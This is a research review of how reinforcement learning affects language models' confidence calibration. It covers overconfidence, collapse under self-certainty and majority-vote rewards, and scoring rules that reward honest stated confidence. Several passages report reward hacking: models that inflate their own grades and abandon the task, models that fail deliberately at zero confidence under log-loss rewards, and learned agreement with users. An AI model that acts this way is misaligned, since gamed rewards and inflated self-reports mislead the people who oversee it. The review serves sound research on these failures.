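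They also reported the overconfident part of the calibration error, which counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. The table below gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Its last row is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Token-based, before | Token-based, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
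|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfident part | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Telling right from wrong | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

For token-based confidence, the total calibration error fell, but the overconfident part rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The total can fall simply because the model gets more questions right, which brings its accuracy closer to its already high confidence. On three programming benchmarks, the average total also fell, from 0.339 to 0.287, while the overconfident part rose from 0.314 to 0.339. For stated confidence, both measures improved on the mathematics benchmarks, but the confidence values ended up almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

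The paper's exact figures call for caution because some are inconsistent. By its own formula, the overconfident part can't be larger than the total, yet after training the part is 0.362 and the total is 0.248. The published figures must come from a different calculation, perhaps an average over the overconfident groups alone. The confidence curve doesn't match the table either. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the trained model got 42.5 percent of the problems right. An average confidence of 0.98 on those problems would mean a calibration error of at least 0.55, but the table gives 0.370. The curve may describe different problems or a differently scaled score. The rise in confidence is therefore more credible than any particular size for the effect.

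### Why the probabilities sharpen

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that overconfidence follows from the structure of correctness-only training. For a given prompt, the expected reward is the total probability that the model assigns to correct responses:

J = Σ P(response), summed over all correct responses

J can't exceed 1, and a model reaches 1 by putting all its probability on a single correct response. The paper calls this mode collapse.

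However, a model that divides its probability equally between two correct responses also gets J = 1. According to the appendix, any spread over correct responses is equally good, so maximizing the reward can lead to collapse but doesn't have to. The result also assumes that nothing else in training favors variety. Nothing explicitly did so in the experiments, because the penalty for differing from the original model was set to zero.

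A model that collapses onto a correct response is well calibrated, not overconfident, because it is both certain and right. Ma and colleagues explain confident errors by arguing that extreme probabilities carry over to similar prompts, where the correct answer may be different. That is plausible, but it is an argument about how networks generalize, which the proof doesn't cover.

A more direct explanation is that training for reward favors always guessing the most likely answer. Suppose a model is asked many questions for which, as far as it can tell, answer A is right 40 percent of the time and B and C are each right 30 percent of the time. If it gives each answer with those probabilities, it is right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if it always answers A. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A toward 1, although A is no more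 likely to be right than before.

A token probability changes meaning during training. After pretraining, it is a forecast of what text comes next, but after reinforcement learning, it is the probability that the model will choose a particular action. An agent can be right to choose an action every time even when it is unsure the action will succeed. For instance, the robot at the bridge should always cross when it is 90 percent confident of success. The trained model will therefore seem overconfident to anyone who reads its probabilities as confidence.

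### Preference training

Preference training can produce overconfidence in a different way, because the reward comes from people's choices between answers. Suppose raters who can't check an answer choose a confident version over a hedged one 60 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to these choices with the usual formula for preferences scores the confident version higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, whether or not the answer is true.

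Reinforcement learning can greatly strengthen this mild preference. With the common penalty for departing from the original model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a score lead of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the confident version by about 60. A model that originally hedged half the time would hedge in fewer than 2 percent of its answers.

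Raters' preference for agreement can enter the reward in the same way. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and raters slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model will score agreement higher. The language model can then learn to agree, even if it would name Canberra when asked neutrally. Training can also shift a model's stated reasons to support the conclusions that earn reward.

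The best-known evidence is a pair of plots that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. The plots compare GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with its confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave the letters A to D. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. The plots show the combined effect of that stage on one model, so they can't show how much of the change, if any, came from raters preferring confident answers.

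Moon gives more recent evidence on smaller models, comparing public checkpoints of four model families from before and after training on preference data. On 500 multiple-choice questions, overconfidence, measured as the gap between the probability of the chosen option and the accuracy, grew by an average of 9.3 percentage points after this training. The comparison is observational, and the four families draw on only two main sources of preference data, so the result might not hold for other training recipes.

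The damage to token probabilities can sometimes be repaired with a simple adjustment. Moon recalls a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature, a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. For example, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of two options from 98 and 2 percent to 87.5 and 12.5 percent. Changing the temperature keeps the options in the same order, so if it repairs calibration, the training had mostly exaggerated the model's confidence and left the underlying information in place.

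### Were the models calibrated to begin with?

Plots for GPT-4 suggest that models start out well calibrated and lose that calibration in later training. But Ma and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.311 before their training began, and every "base" model they tested on a set of competition problems had an error above 0.3.

In the GPT-4 plot, "base" means a model straight after pretraining, but in Ma and colleagues' tables it means a model before their own correctness-only training. Both of their base models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions, so they could already have suffered much of the calibration loss that GPT-4's second plot shows.

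Token probabilities also measure different things in multiple-choice answers and worked solutions. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is the model's probability for one complete answer. A worked solution to a mathematics problem has hundreds of tokens, most of which are easy to predict whether or not the conclusion is right. Their probabilities depend more on how routine the wording is than on whether the answer is correct.

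Calibration error also depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. The same untrained Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.075 on MATH-500, where it got 84.7 percent right, and 0.461 on the 2024 AIME, where it got 27.5 percent right. A model that is about 90 percent confident on every question will look well calibrated on an easy test and badly overconfident on a hard one.

Kalai and colleagues' proof uses an even weaker form of calibration. Their measure of miscalibration, δ, compares the model's text with the training text at a single probability threshold, and even a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero. A model can therefore have a small δ after pretraining and still make large errors in its confidence about particular answers.

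### Where the distortion sits

Most of the evidence suggests that after training, an overconfident model still has information about which of its answers are wrong, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect that information. Training also seems to erase some of it.

In Ma and colleagues' table, token-based confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well after training, at 0.749, while stated confidence had fallen to 0.532. In the earlier studies of activations, probes were likewise often better calibrated than stated probabilities. A model can therefore contain a usable signal about its errors and still write "95 percent" after nearly every answer.

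Ma and colleagues interpret their results more pessimistically, concluding that training distorted the model's internal representation. They fitted a small classifier to the trained model's outputs to predict whether its answers were right, and it scored only 0.575. But the classifier's inputs were token probabilities, not activations, and the plain token-based score did much better on the same model. A weak classifier explains the classifier's low score at least as well as lost information does.

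Moon tested whether a model's judgment of its own answers is good enough to guide when it abstains. In a fresh chat, each model judged whether its earlier answer was correct, and Moon scored the answer using the probabilities the model gave to "correct" and "incorrect". If the models had abstained on the answers with the lowest scores, they would have withheld about 7 fewer right answers per 100 abstentions than they actually did. The comparison is fragile because a model's answer to the same question sometimes changed with the prompt.

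A program outside the model can also apply the threshold. Moon rescaled these scores using questions with known answers and let the model's answer through only if the rescaled score exceeded t. When the scores were rescaled on the same set of questions, this did better at a threshold of 50 percent than instructing the model to answer or write "I abstain". When Moon rescaled the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to a different set, the program did worse than that instruction at a threshold of 75 percent. The scores are informative, but someone still has to check them against correct answers to the kind of question the model will face.

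## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence

Training that rewards only correctness needs a right answer, or a program that can check answers, for every practice problem. Experts are expensive, and nobody may know the answers to the hardest problems. Some developers therefore compute the reward from the model's own outputs. The reward is higher when the model is more certain or when its repeated answers agree, and nobody checks whether the answers are right.

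Rewarding a model for its own confidence can work for a while, because that confidence usually carries some information about the model's errors. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, agreement among ten answers helped separate right answers from wrong ones. But the model can also increase its reward just by becoming more confident, even if its answers don't improve.

### Certainty and agreement

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these intrinsic rewards into those based on certainty and those based on agreement.

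Certainty rewards use the model's token probabilities. An example is self-certainty, the only reward in Intuitor, a method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2025. For each token in an answer, it measures how far the model's probabilities were from a uniform distribution, which would give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With V tokens in the vocabulary and T tokens in the answer, the reward is

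(1/T) × Σ over positions t of [ (1/V) × Σ over tokens v of log( (1/V) / pₜ(v) ) ]

If the vocabulary had only two tokens, probabilities of 50 and 50 percent would score 0, 90 and 10 percent would score 0.51, and 99 and 1 percent would score 1.61. Other methods reward low entropy, meaning the probabilities are less widely spread. In the same three cases, entropy is 0.69, 0.33 and 0.06.

Agreement rewards compare several answers to the same question. In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), also from 2025, the most common answer serves as the answer key:

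reward = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 five times, 15 twice and 20 once. Each 12 gets a reward of 1 because it is the most common answer, and the others get 0, even if the right answer is 15. The rest of the method is the same as in correctness-only training. Yuxin Zuo is the first author of TTRL and also a lead author of He and colleagues' paper, which is the most thorough criticism of the method.

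A language model trained for certainty writes the text it has to predict, so it can make its observations predictable without the delusion box that Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent needs.

### How the leading answer pulls ahead

He and colleagues work out what a majority-vote reward does to a model's probabilities. With the usual penalty, of weight β, for changing the model, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), as in preference training. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, so if the majority answer has probability p, its odds p / (1 − p) grow by a fixed factor:

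new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. Suppose a model gives one answer 40 percent of the time, more often than any other. Full optimization raises the odds of that answer from 0.67 to 1.81, a probability of 64 percent. When the changed model answers the question again, the same answer wins the vote, and two more rounds raise its probability to 83 and then 93 percent. The calculation is the same whether the answer is true or false.

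The probability keeps growing because each round starts from the current model. If the penalty were always measured against the original model, full optimization would stop at 64 percent no matter how many rounds followed. He and colleagues used no penalty in most of their experiments, and adding one with a weight of 0.005 delayed the model's decline by only about 40 steps. They think the reward and the penalty conflicted and made training unstable. Their formula suggests a simpler reason. With a weight of 0.005, the odds can still grow by a factor of e^200, so the penalty hardly restrains the model.

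The majority answer's probability provably converges to 100 percent if the same answer wins the vote in every round and every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. If every update reached the optimum, the combined probability of the other answers would eventually shrink by a factor of e^(1/β) per round.

Real updates change the model much less. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four problems, drawing 1,024 answers for each vote. The leading answers started with 7 to 15 percent of the votes. Their share rose to 18 to 40 percent after ten steps and to at least 98.5 percent after 50, and the same answer led throughout on each problem.

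Normal training draws only about eight answers, so the result of the vote depends more on luck. If a model gives answer A 60 percent of the time and answer B the rest, B wins about 17 percent of eight-answer votes outright. The first assumption is therefore less reliable in normal training than in the four-problem test.

The theorem also doesn't predict that the model will get worse at its task. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 percent of problems, while a single sampled answer is right 45 percent of the time. A model that converged as the theorem describes would always give its most common answer, so its accuracy would rise from 45 to 60 percent and stay there.

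However, the model's calibration would get worse. It would be almost certain of every answer, including the 40 percent it got wrong, so its expected calibration error would be about 0.40. Its answers to a problem would agree just as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so agreement would no longer help find errors.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes raised accuracy on three sets of competition problems at least as much as training on the true answers did. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

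The same thing happened with nearly every setting tested across five intrinsic rewards. In a longer run that combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems.

Training was less stable when the model drew more answers for each vote. With 32 answers, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220, while with eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass. A larger vote is a better estimate of which answer the model favors, but it adds no information about which answer is right.

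The theorem can't explain why accuracy fell almost to zero, since a model that kept its original majority answers would still get many problems right. Training on one problem must have changed the model's answers to others. In the extreme case, a model could give the same reply to every question, and that reply would always be the majority answer. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Shafayat and colleagues that observed this.

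One check by He and colleagues also suggests that damage spreads between problems. They had the model answer 1,024 problems once, computed the majority-vote rewards, and then made 1,024 updates without recomputing them. The model's answers came to agree completely, and its accuracy on the three sets of competition problems dropped to zero.

Some models lasted much longer than others. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For a related model that DeepSeek had already trained on worked solutions, the majority-vote rewards matched the true rewards more than 80 percent of the time throughout the run.

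He et al. propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. This measure predicted the gains well across seven models and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They say it needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where less than 1 percent of the rewards match the true ones, and finding that point requires true answers.

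### Short answers and repetition

Different rewards led to different kinds of failure. One of the five rewards multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so longer answers score lower. He and colleagues found that the model began to give very short answers under this reward. They suggest that averaging over the tokens would probably reduce this bias.

Two of the rewards also average a measure of certainty over the whole answer, so a model can raise the average by adding text that is easy to predict. A phrase becomes very easy to predict once it has appeared several times, and models trained on these rewards filled their answers with repetition.

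Self-certainty and majority voting held up better and did not collapse within one pass through the problems. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Intuitor's self-certainty reward can also keep rising while accuracy falls. Between steps 30 and 80 of one run, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, and accuracy fell from 73.4 percent to zero.

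Lu and colleagues also examined answers from a model trained this way. In one answer, the model needed the divisors of 284. It calculated that 284 / 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list, then checked the list repeatedly without noticing the omission. Its average self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 at the checkpoint where the model was most accurate.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether intrinsic reward corrects mistakes, He and colleagues picked 25 problems at random and trained a fresh copy of the model on each. The reward was the average log probability of the tokens in the answer. After 100 rounds, the model's preferred answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it had favored at the start.

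On the two problems where training corrected the model's answer, its preferred answer was wrong at the start, but the most probable of the eight answers it sampled in each round was usually right. The training favored answers that already had a high probability, and here those answers happened to be correct, so the corrections don't mean that the reward detected an error.

He and colleagues then trained the model on each of six other problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. It stayed wrong on those problems but learned to solve two it hadn't trained on. These were the same two it had corrected earlier, so its answers to them were already close to changing. This shows that training on wrong answers can improve answers to other problems, but the test problems were unusually favorable.

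### Where intrinsic reward helps

Training on majority votes was safe when the training set contained few problems. He et al. trained the model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while the model's actual performance got worse. When they repeated the runs at the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

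A small training set may change the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

The way the algorithm calculates updates may also help. Once all eight answers to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, and the model stops learning from that problem. With only 32 problems, the model's answers soon agree on all of them, while a large set still has problems on which they differ.

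This makes intrinsic reward suitable for test-time training, in which a model practices, without seeing the solutions, on the questions it has to answer. He et al. tried this with 40 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition. The model improved on those problems and on a separate set from the AIME, and its accuracy did not later collapse.

They also chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 training steps, the model's answers were nearly unanimous, and its majority answer was wrong on all 32. Yet the model became more accurate on the AMC and AIME problems.

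The model can't have learned correct solutions from those 32 problems. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues attributes the early gains from intrinsic reward to learning the right output format, and Joarder and colleagues' results fit that explanation. Their Qwen2.5-1.5B model scored 1.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when it had to put its answer in a required format. After 40 steps of training on self-certainty alone, it scored 72.9 percent. The model can hardly have learned that much arithmetic in 40 steps from a reward that doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct, so it must have known most of it already.

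### Letting a model grade itself

He and colleagues hoped to get around these limits with tasks that are easier to check than to solve. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination is hard, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The model attempted a puzzle, then judged whether its own solution was correct, and this judgement was the reward.

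This worked much better than rewarding low entropy. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model started to exploit them, but they later recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The accuracy of a version of the model trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. The base version learned with only one of the two checking prompts that He and colleagues tried.

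He et al. classify this reward as external because it relies on checking a solution being easier than finding one. But the model still does the checking, so the result depends on what the model believes, which a stricter definition of an external check would rule out. The reward probably worked because the model could already do the arithmetic needed to check a solution.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when checking is harder. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on single-digit arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on writing one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each model trained under three conditions:

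- The reward was an external score of the answer.
- The model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the external score.
- The model graded its own answer, and the grade was the reward.

When Llama was rewarded with its own grades for summaries, its average reward rose to about 0.95, but the summaries' external score was only about 0.05. With external reward, the external score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward.

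Much of the inflation for summaries therefore appeared without any reward for it. Some of it may have arisen because the external score, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a good summary usually uses many different words. A model that gave a decent summary 0.75 might have been grading on a different scale. That difference in scale doesn't explain the gap between the two conditions, since both used the same grading prompt.

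Inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks, where honest work is less certain to be rewarded. The difference between the tasks is weak evidence for this, because accuracy also limits inflation. A model that is right 80 percent of the time can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20 on average, even if it gives itself full marks every time.

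### Is the result built into the experiment?

Africa and Ting prove that an agent will prefer to tamper with its reward under conditions that closely resemble their experiment. Suppose tampering always earns the maximum reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r per step, where r is below 1. Tampering at every step is worth 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. Doing one step of honest work first is worth at most r + γ / (1 − γ), which is less by at least 1 − r. If honest work earns at most 0.2, tampering is better by at least 0.8.

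When a model's reward is the grade it gives itself, it earns the most by awarding itself a 1. As far as the grades are concerned, then, the experiment largely just confirms that training raises whatever developers reward. The updates reinforced the words of the grade as well as those of the answer, so we would expect the grades to rise.

The proof doesn't cover the quality of the summaries. A model could write the best summary it can and still give itself a 1. Mistral did something like this in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75 percent of the answers right. Llama mostly stopped doing the task. The experiment also shows that ordinary training can lead a model to the shortcut within 500 rounds, which the proof doesn't establish.

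Both models are small, and larger ones might either resist inflating their grades or do it less obviously. Africa and Ting also warn that removing the grade from the reward might not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating its grades. It could still do so to influence whether its developers deploy it, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Combining two rewards

He and colleagues call collapse inevitable. Two later methods challenge this claim.

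In a May 2026 paper, Joarder and colleagues combined rewards for self-certainty and agreement so that each would limit the other's failure. In their runs, a model rewarded only for self-certainty shortened its answers from about 990 tokens to about 100, nearly all of them predictable. A model rewarded only for agreement wrote longer and more random text that kept ending in the same answer. The researchers rescaled the two rewards separately within each group of answers because self-certainty has larger values and would otherwise have dominated the training.

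They also added a penalty, called KL-Cov, for changing certain tokens too quickly. For each token, they calculate

(log probability − average log probability) × (answer's relative reward − average relative reward)

The product is large when a token is already likely and appears in an answer that earned a high reward. Reinforcing such tokens makes the model's text less varied. The penalty applies only to the 2 percent of tokens with the largest products.

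The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's best and final accuracy on GSM8K. Training ended at step 280 for agreement alone and at step 340 for the others.

| Reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| Self-certainty | 72.9% | 0.0% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Both | 73.2% | 1.1% |
| Both, with the penalty | 73.0% | 64.9% |

Both the combination and the penalty were necessary here. Joarder and colleagues found that adding the penalty to self-certainty alone delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

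The full method did even better on a model with 7 billion parameters. After 240 steps it scored 91.5 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for training on true answers and zero for Intuitor. A random answer was right 89.9 percent of the time, but at least one of eight was right on 96.7 percent of problems, so the model was still giving varied answers rather than one answer to everything.

In principle, though, the combined reward has the same weakness as its parts. A model that gave one short, predictable answer to every question would score highly on both certainty and agreement. The penalty doesn't remove this incentive, because it compares the model with the version that wrote the current batch of answers. It therefore limits how fast the model changes but not how much it can eventually change.

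It is also unclear how much longer the method would have lasted. Joarder and colleagues' longest runs covered about 43,000 prompts, counting repeats, while He and colleagues' most stable run covered about 64,000 before it collapsed. The comparison is rough because Joarder and colleagues used different models and a learning rate three times as high. Their smallest model had already fallen 8 percentage points from its peak, and they ran each experiment only once. They claim only that the method resists collapse over the lengths they tested.

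### Rewarding only broad agreement about certainty

Lu and colleagues' method, Selective Internal Feedback (October 2026), uses only self-certainty but makes the reward harder to earn. An answer's average self-certainty can be high because of a few extremely certain tokens, even if certainty was low at the step that mattered. When Lu and colleagues rewarded only the most certain tenth of an answer's tokens, accuracy rose quickly and then fell a long way. The model kept more of its early improvement when they rewarded only the least certain tenth.

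Their method therefore compares answers at many levels of certainty:

1. It sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and calculates the average certainty in ten windows spread along this ranking.
2. It compares every pair of answers to the same question. One answer beats another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it doesn't.
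4. Answers that are too short take no part in the comparison, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same reward.

After training, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3 percent accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests, up from 39.2 percent for the original model. The method's best average was 46.6 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for Intuitor's best checkpoint.

Simpler changes to Intuitor didn't have the same effect as the full method. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the two most certain answers in each group, validation accuracy peaked at 75.9 percent and ended at 6.1 percent. When they randomly discarded 40 percent of the answers, it ended at 15.1 percent. In a separate comparison, requiring a minimum length helped, but less than the full method.

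The method's accuracy on the practice problems still fell between the middle and the end of training, from 75.2 to 71.1 percent, but Intuitor's fell much further, from 68.6 to 24.6 percent. Lu and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters on a fairly small set of training problems, so the method might behave differently at larger scales.

Given these results, "inevitable" is too strong. The theorem by He and colleagues doesn't imply that accuracy will collapse, and both newer methods kept most of their gains for as long as their developers trained the models. But neither method gives the model new information about which answers are right. If a model is confidently wrong about a problem, training will still tend to reward its wrong answer.

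The main results of both papers also concern accuracy, which doesn't show whether the models' confidence still distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Checking this requires some known correct answers, which developers can also use for training. In *DE-Venus*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report beating fully labelled training on public benchmarks with only 10 percent of the labels.

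## Rewarding stated confidence for matching outcomes

Developers who have the correct answers to some questions can use them to train a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. They ask the model to state how likely its answer is to be right and base the reward partly on that number. Suppose a customer asks a waiter how likely it is that the soup contains nuts, and tips him only after a laboratory has tested it. With the right formula for the tip, the waiter would expect to earn the most by giving the percentage he actually believed.

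### Why honesty earns the most

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence q. The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated number affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70 percent, 0.25 for 50 percent, and 0.30 for 100 percent. The second term comes from the model's uncertainty about the answer, which it can reduce only by finding an answer it is more certain of.

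Some rules that look just as reasonable don't reward honesty. Suppose the loss were the distance between q and the outcome, so that the loss was 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one. At p = 0.7, stating 70 percent would give an average loss of 0.42, while stating 100 percent would give only 0.30. A model trained with this rule would learn to round confidence above one half up to 100 percent and confidence below one half down to zero.

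The logarithmic score, or log loss, is proper like the Brier score, so it also rewards honesty. For an answer stated with confidence q, the penalty is −log q if the answer is right and −log(1 − q) if it is wrong. Log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer stated at 99 percent is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss, and at 100 percent the log loss is infinite.

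### Rewarding the answer and the number together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier loss from the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. During training, the model reasons about a question, writes an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is

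1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

A right answer stated at 80 percent earns 0.96, and a wrong one stated at 80 percent loses 0.64. Subtracting the average Brier loss from the average correctness reward, p, gives an expected reward of

p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, the model earns the most by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. An answer with an even chance of being right then earns 0.25, and one with a 90 percent chance earns 0.81. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance.

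Without the reward for correctness, the model would do better to get every question wrong. The lowest possible Brier loss is zero, and the easiest way to reach it is to give a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. An honest attempt with an even chance of success would have an expected loss of 0.25. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It began to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which brought its accuracy to zero while its calibration was perfect.

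### Why log loss can pay for wrong answers

Log loss can have this effect even when the reward for correctness is still there. If the model states its confidence honestly, correctness minus log loss is worth

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

When a model has a 50 percent chance of being right and reports its confidence honestly, its expected score is about −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which scores 0. An honest attempt has an expected score above zero only if its chance of being right is above about 65 percent.

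The Brier score avoids this because its losses are bounded. At any confidence q, a right answer's Brier loss exceeds a wrong answer's by 1 − 2q, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness always offsets it. Under log loss, the difference is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed reward can offset it at every level of confidence.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right, and state a confidence of 0. The model trained with log loss answered −1 almost every time. The model trained with RLCR's Brier loss kept guessing and was right 34.4 percent of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On ordinary factual questions, however, log loss did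 not cause this behavior, and accuracy was only slightly lower.

In a wider comparison, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find deliberate failure on ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using many different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions from which they removed some of the source material.

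| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier loss makes an honest attempt worth p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. Consistent with this, the model stopped attempting mostly the harder questions. It lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones. By the end of training, it might answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This selective failure is harder to notice than a complete collapse, because a model's overall accuracy could still rise during training while it stopped attempting hard questions.

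The effect varied greatly between datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On an easier mathematics set and on questions with the relevant sources left in, they lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model will find the loophole.

Developers can make log loss safe in practice by giving it less weight or limiting the confidence values. Tan and colleagues gave it a weight of about 0.19 and allowed no confidence below about 0.5 percent. With these settings, deliberate failure was not worthwhile at any permitted level of confidence, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

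*Rewarding Doubt*, a method that Bani-Harouni, Stangel and colleagues first described in 2025, also uses a log score. The reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence, clipped away from 0 and 1 so that no single error has an unlimited penalty. Clipping q to between 1 and 99 percent, for example, limits the penalty to 4.6. The method rewards only the confidence, not the correctness of the answer. Its developers can still preserve accuracy by applying the reward only to the text in which the model assesses and states its confidence.

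### The general condition

Tan and colleagues also work out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. Honest confidence earns the most if f never falls as q rises, g never rises, and their slopes satisfy

q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0

At the honest value of q, a small increase in confidence then gains as much when the answer is right as it loses when the answer is wrong, with each weighted by its probability. The reward also gives the model no incentive to fail on purpose if f is at least as large as g when q is close to zero. RLCR's reward just meets this requirement, since f and g are both 0 at q = 0. Doubling the Brier loss or using log loss would violate it, because f at zero confidence would be −1 with the doubled Brier loss and infinitely negative with log loss.

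Every reward of this kind corresponds to a mixture of Kalai and colleagues' threshold tests, plus an optional bonus for correctness. RLCR's reward is the average score a model would get if the threshold t were drawn at random with density 2(1 − t) and the model answered only when its confidence exceeded t.

The safe rewards still differ in how they treat errors of confidence. RLCR's penalty, (q − p)², treats overstatement and understatement of the same size equally. Another reward in the comparison gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 80 percent, stating 95 percent lowers this reward by about 0.127 on average, while stating 65 percent lowers it by only 0.038. This encourages a model that can't judge its chances exactly to err on the low side.

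In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, models were most overconfident after training that rewarded only correctness, and they became less overconfident as the penalty for overconfidence increased. The exception was Qwen3 4B on difficult mathematics, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results. A developer could use a heavier penalty where overconfidence is more dangerous than excessive caution, as in medical advice.

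### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. In the training version, each question came with eight paragraphs. A third had both of the necessary paragraphs, a third had one, and a third had neither. Questions are much harder to answer without the necessary paragraphs, so the paragraphs supplied contained evidence about the model's chances of answering correctly.

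They tested the trained models on the standard version, with both paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. In the table, "telling right from wrong" is measured as before, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| | Untrained | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
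| HotpotQA: Brier score | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA: telling right from wrong | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
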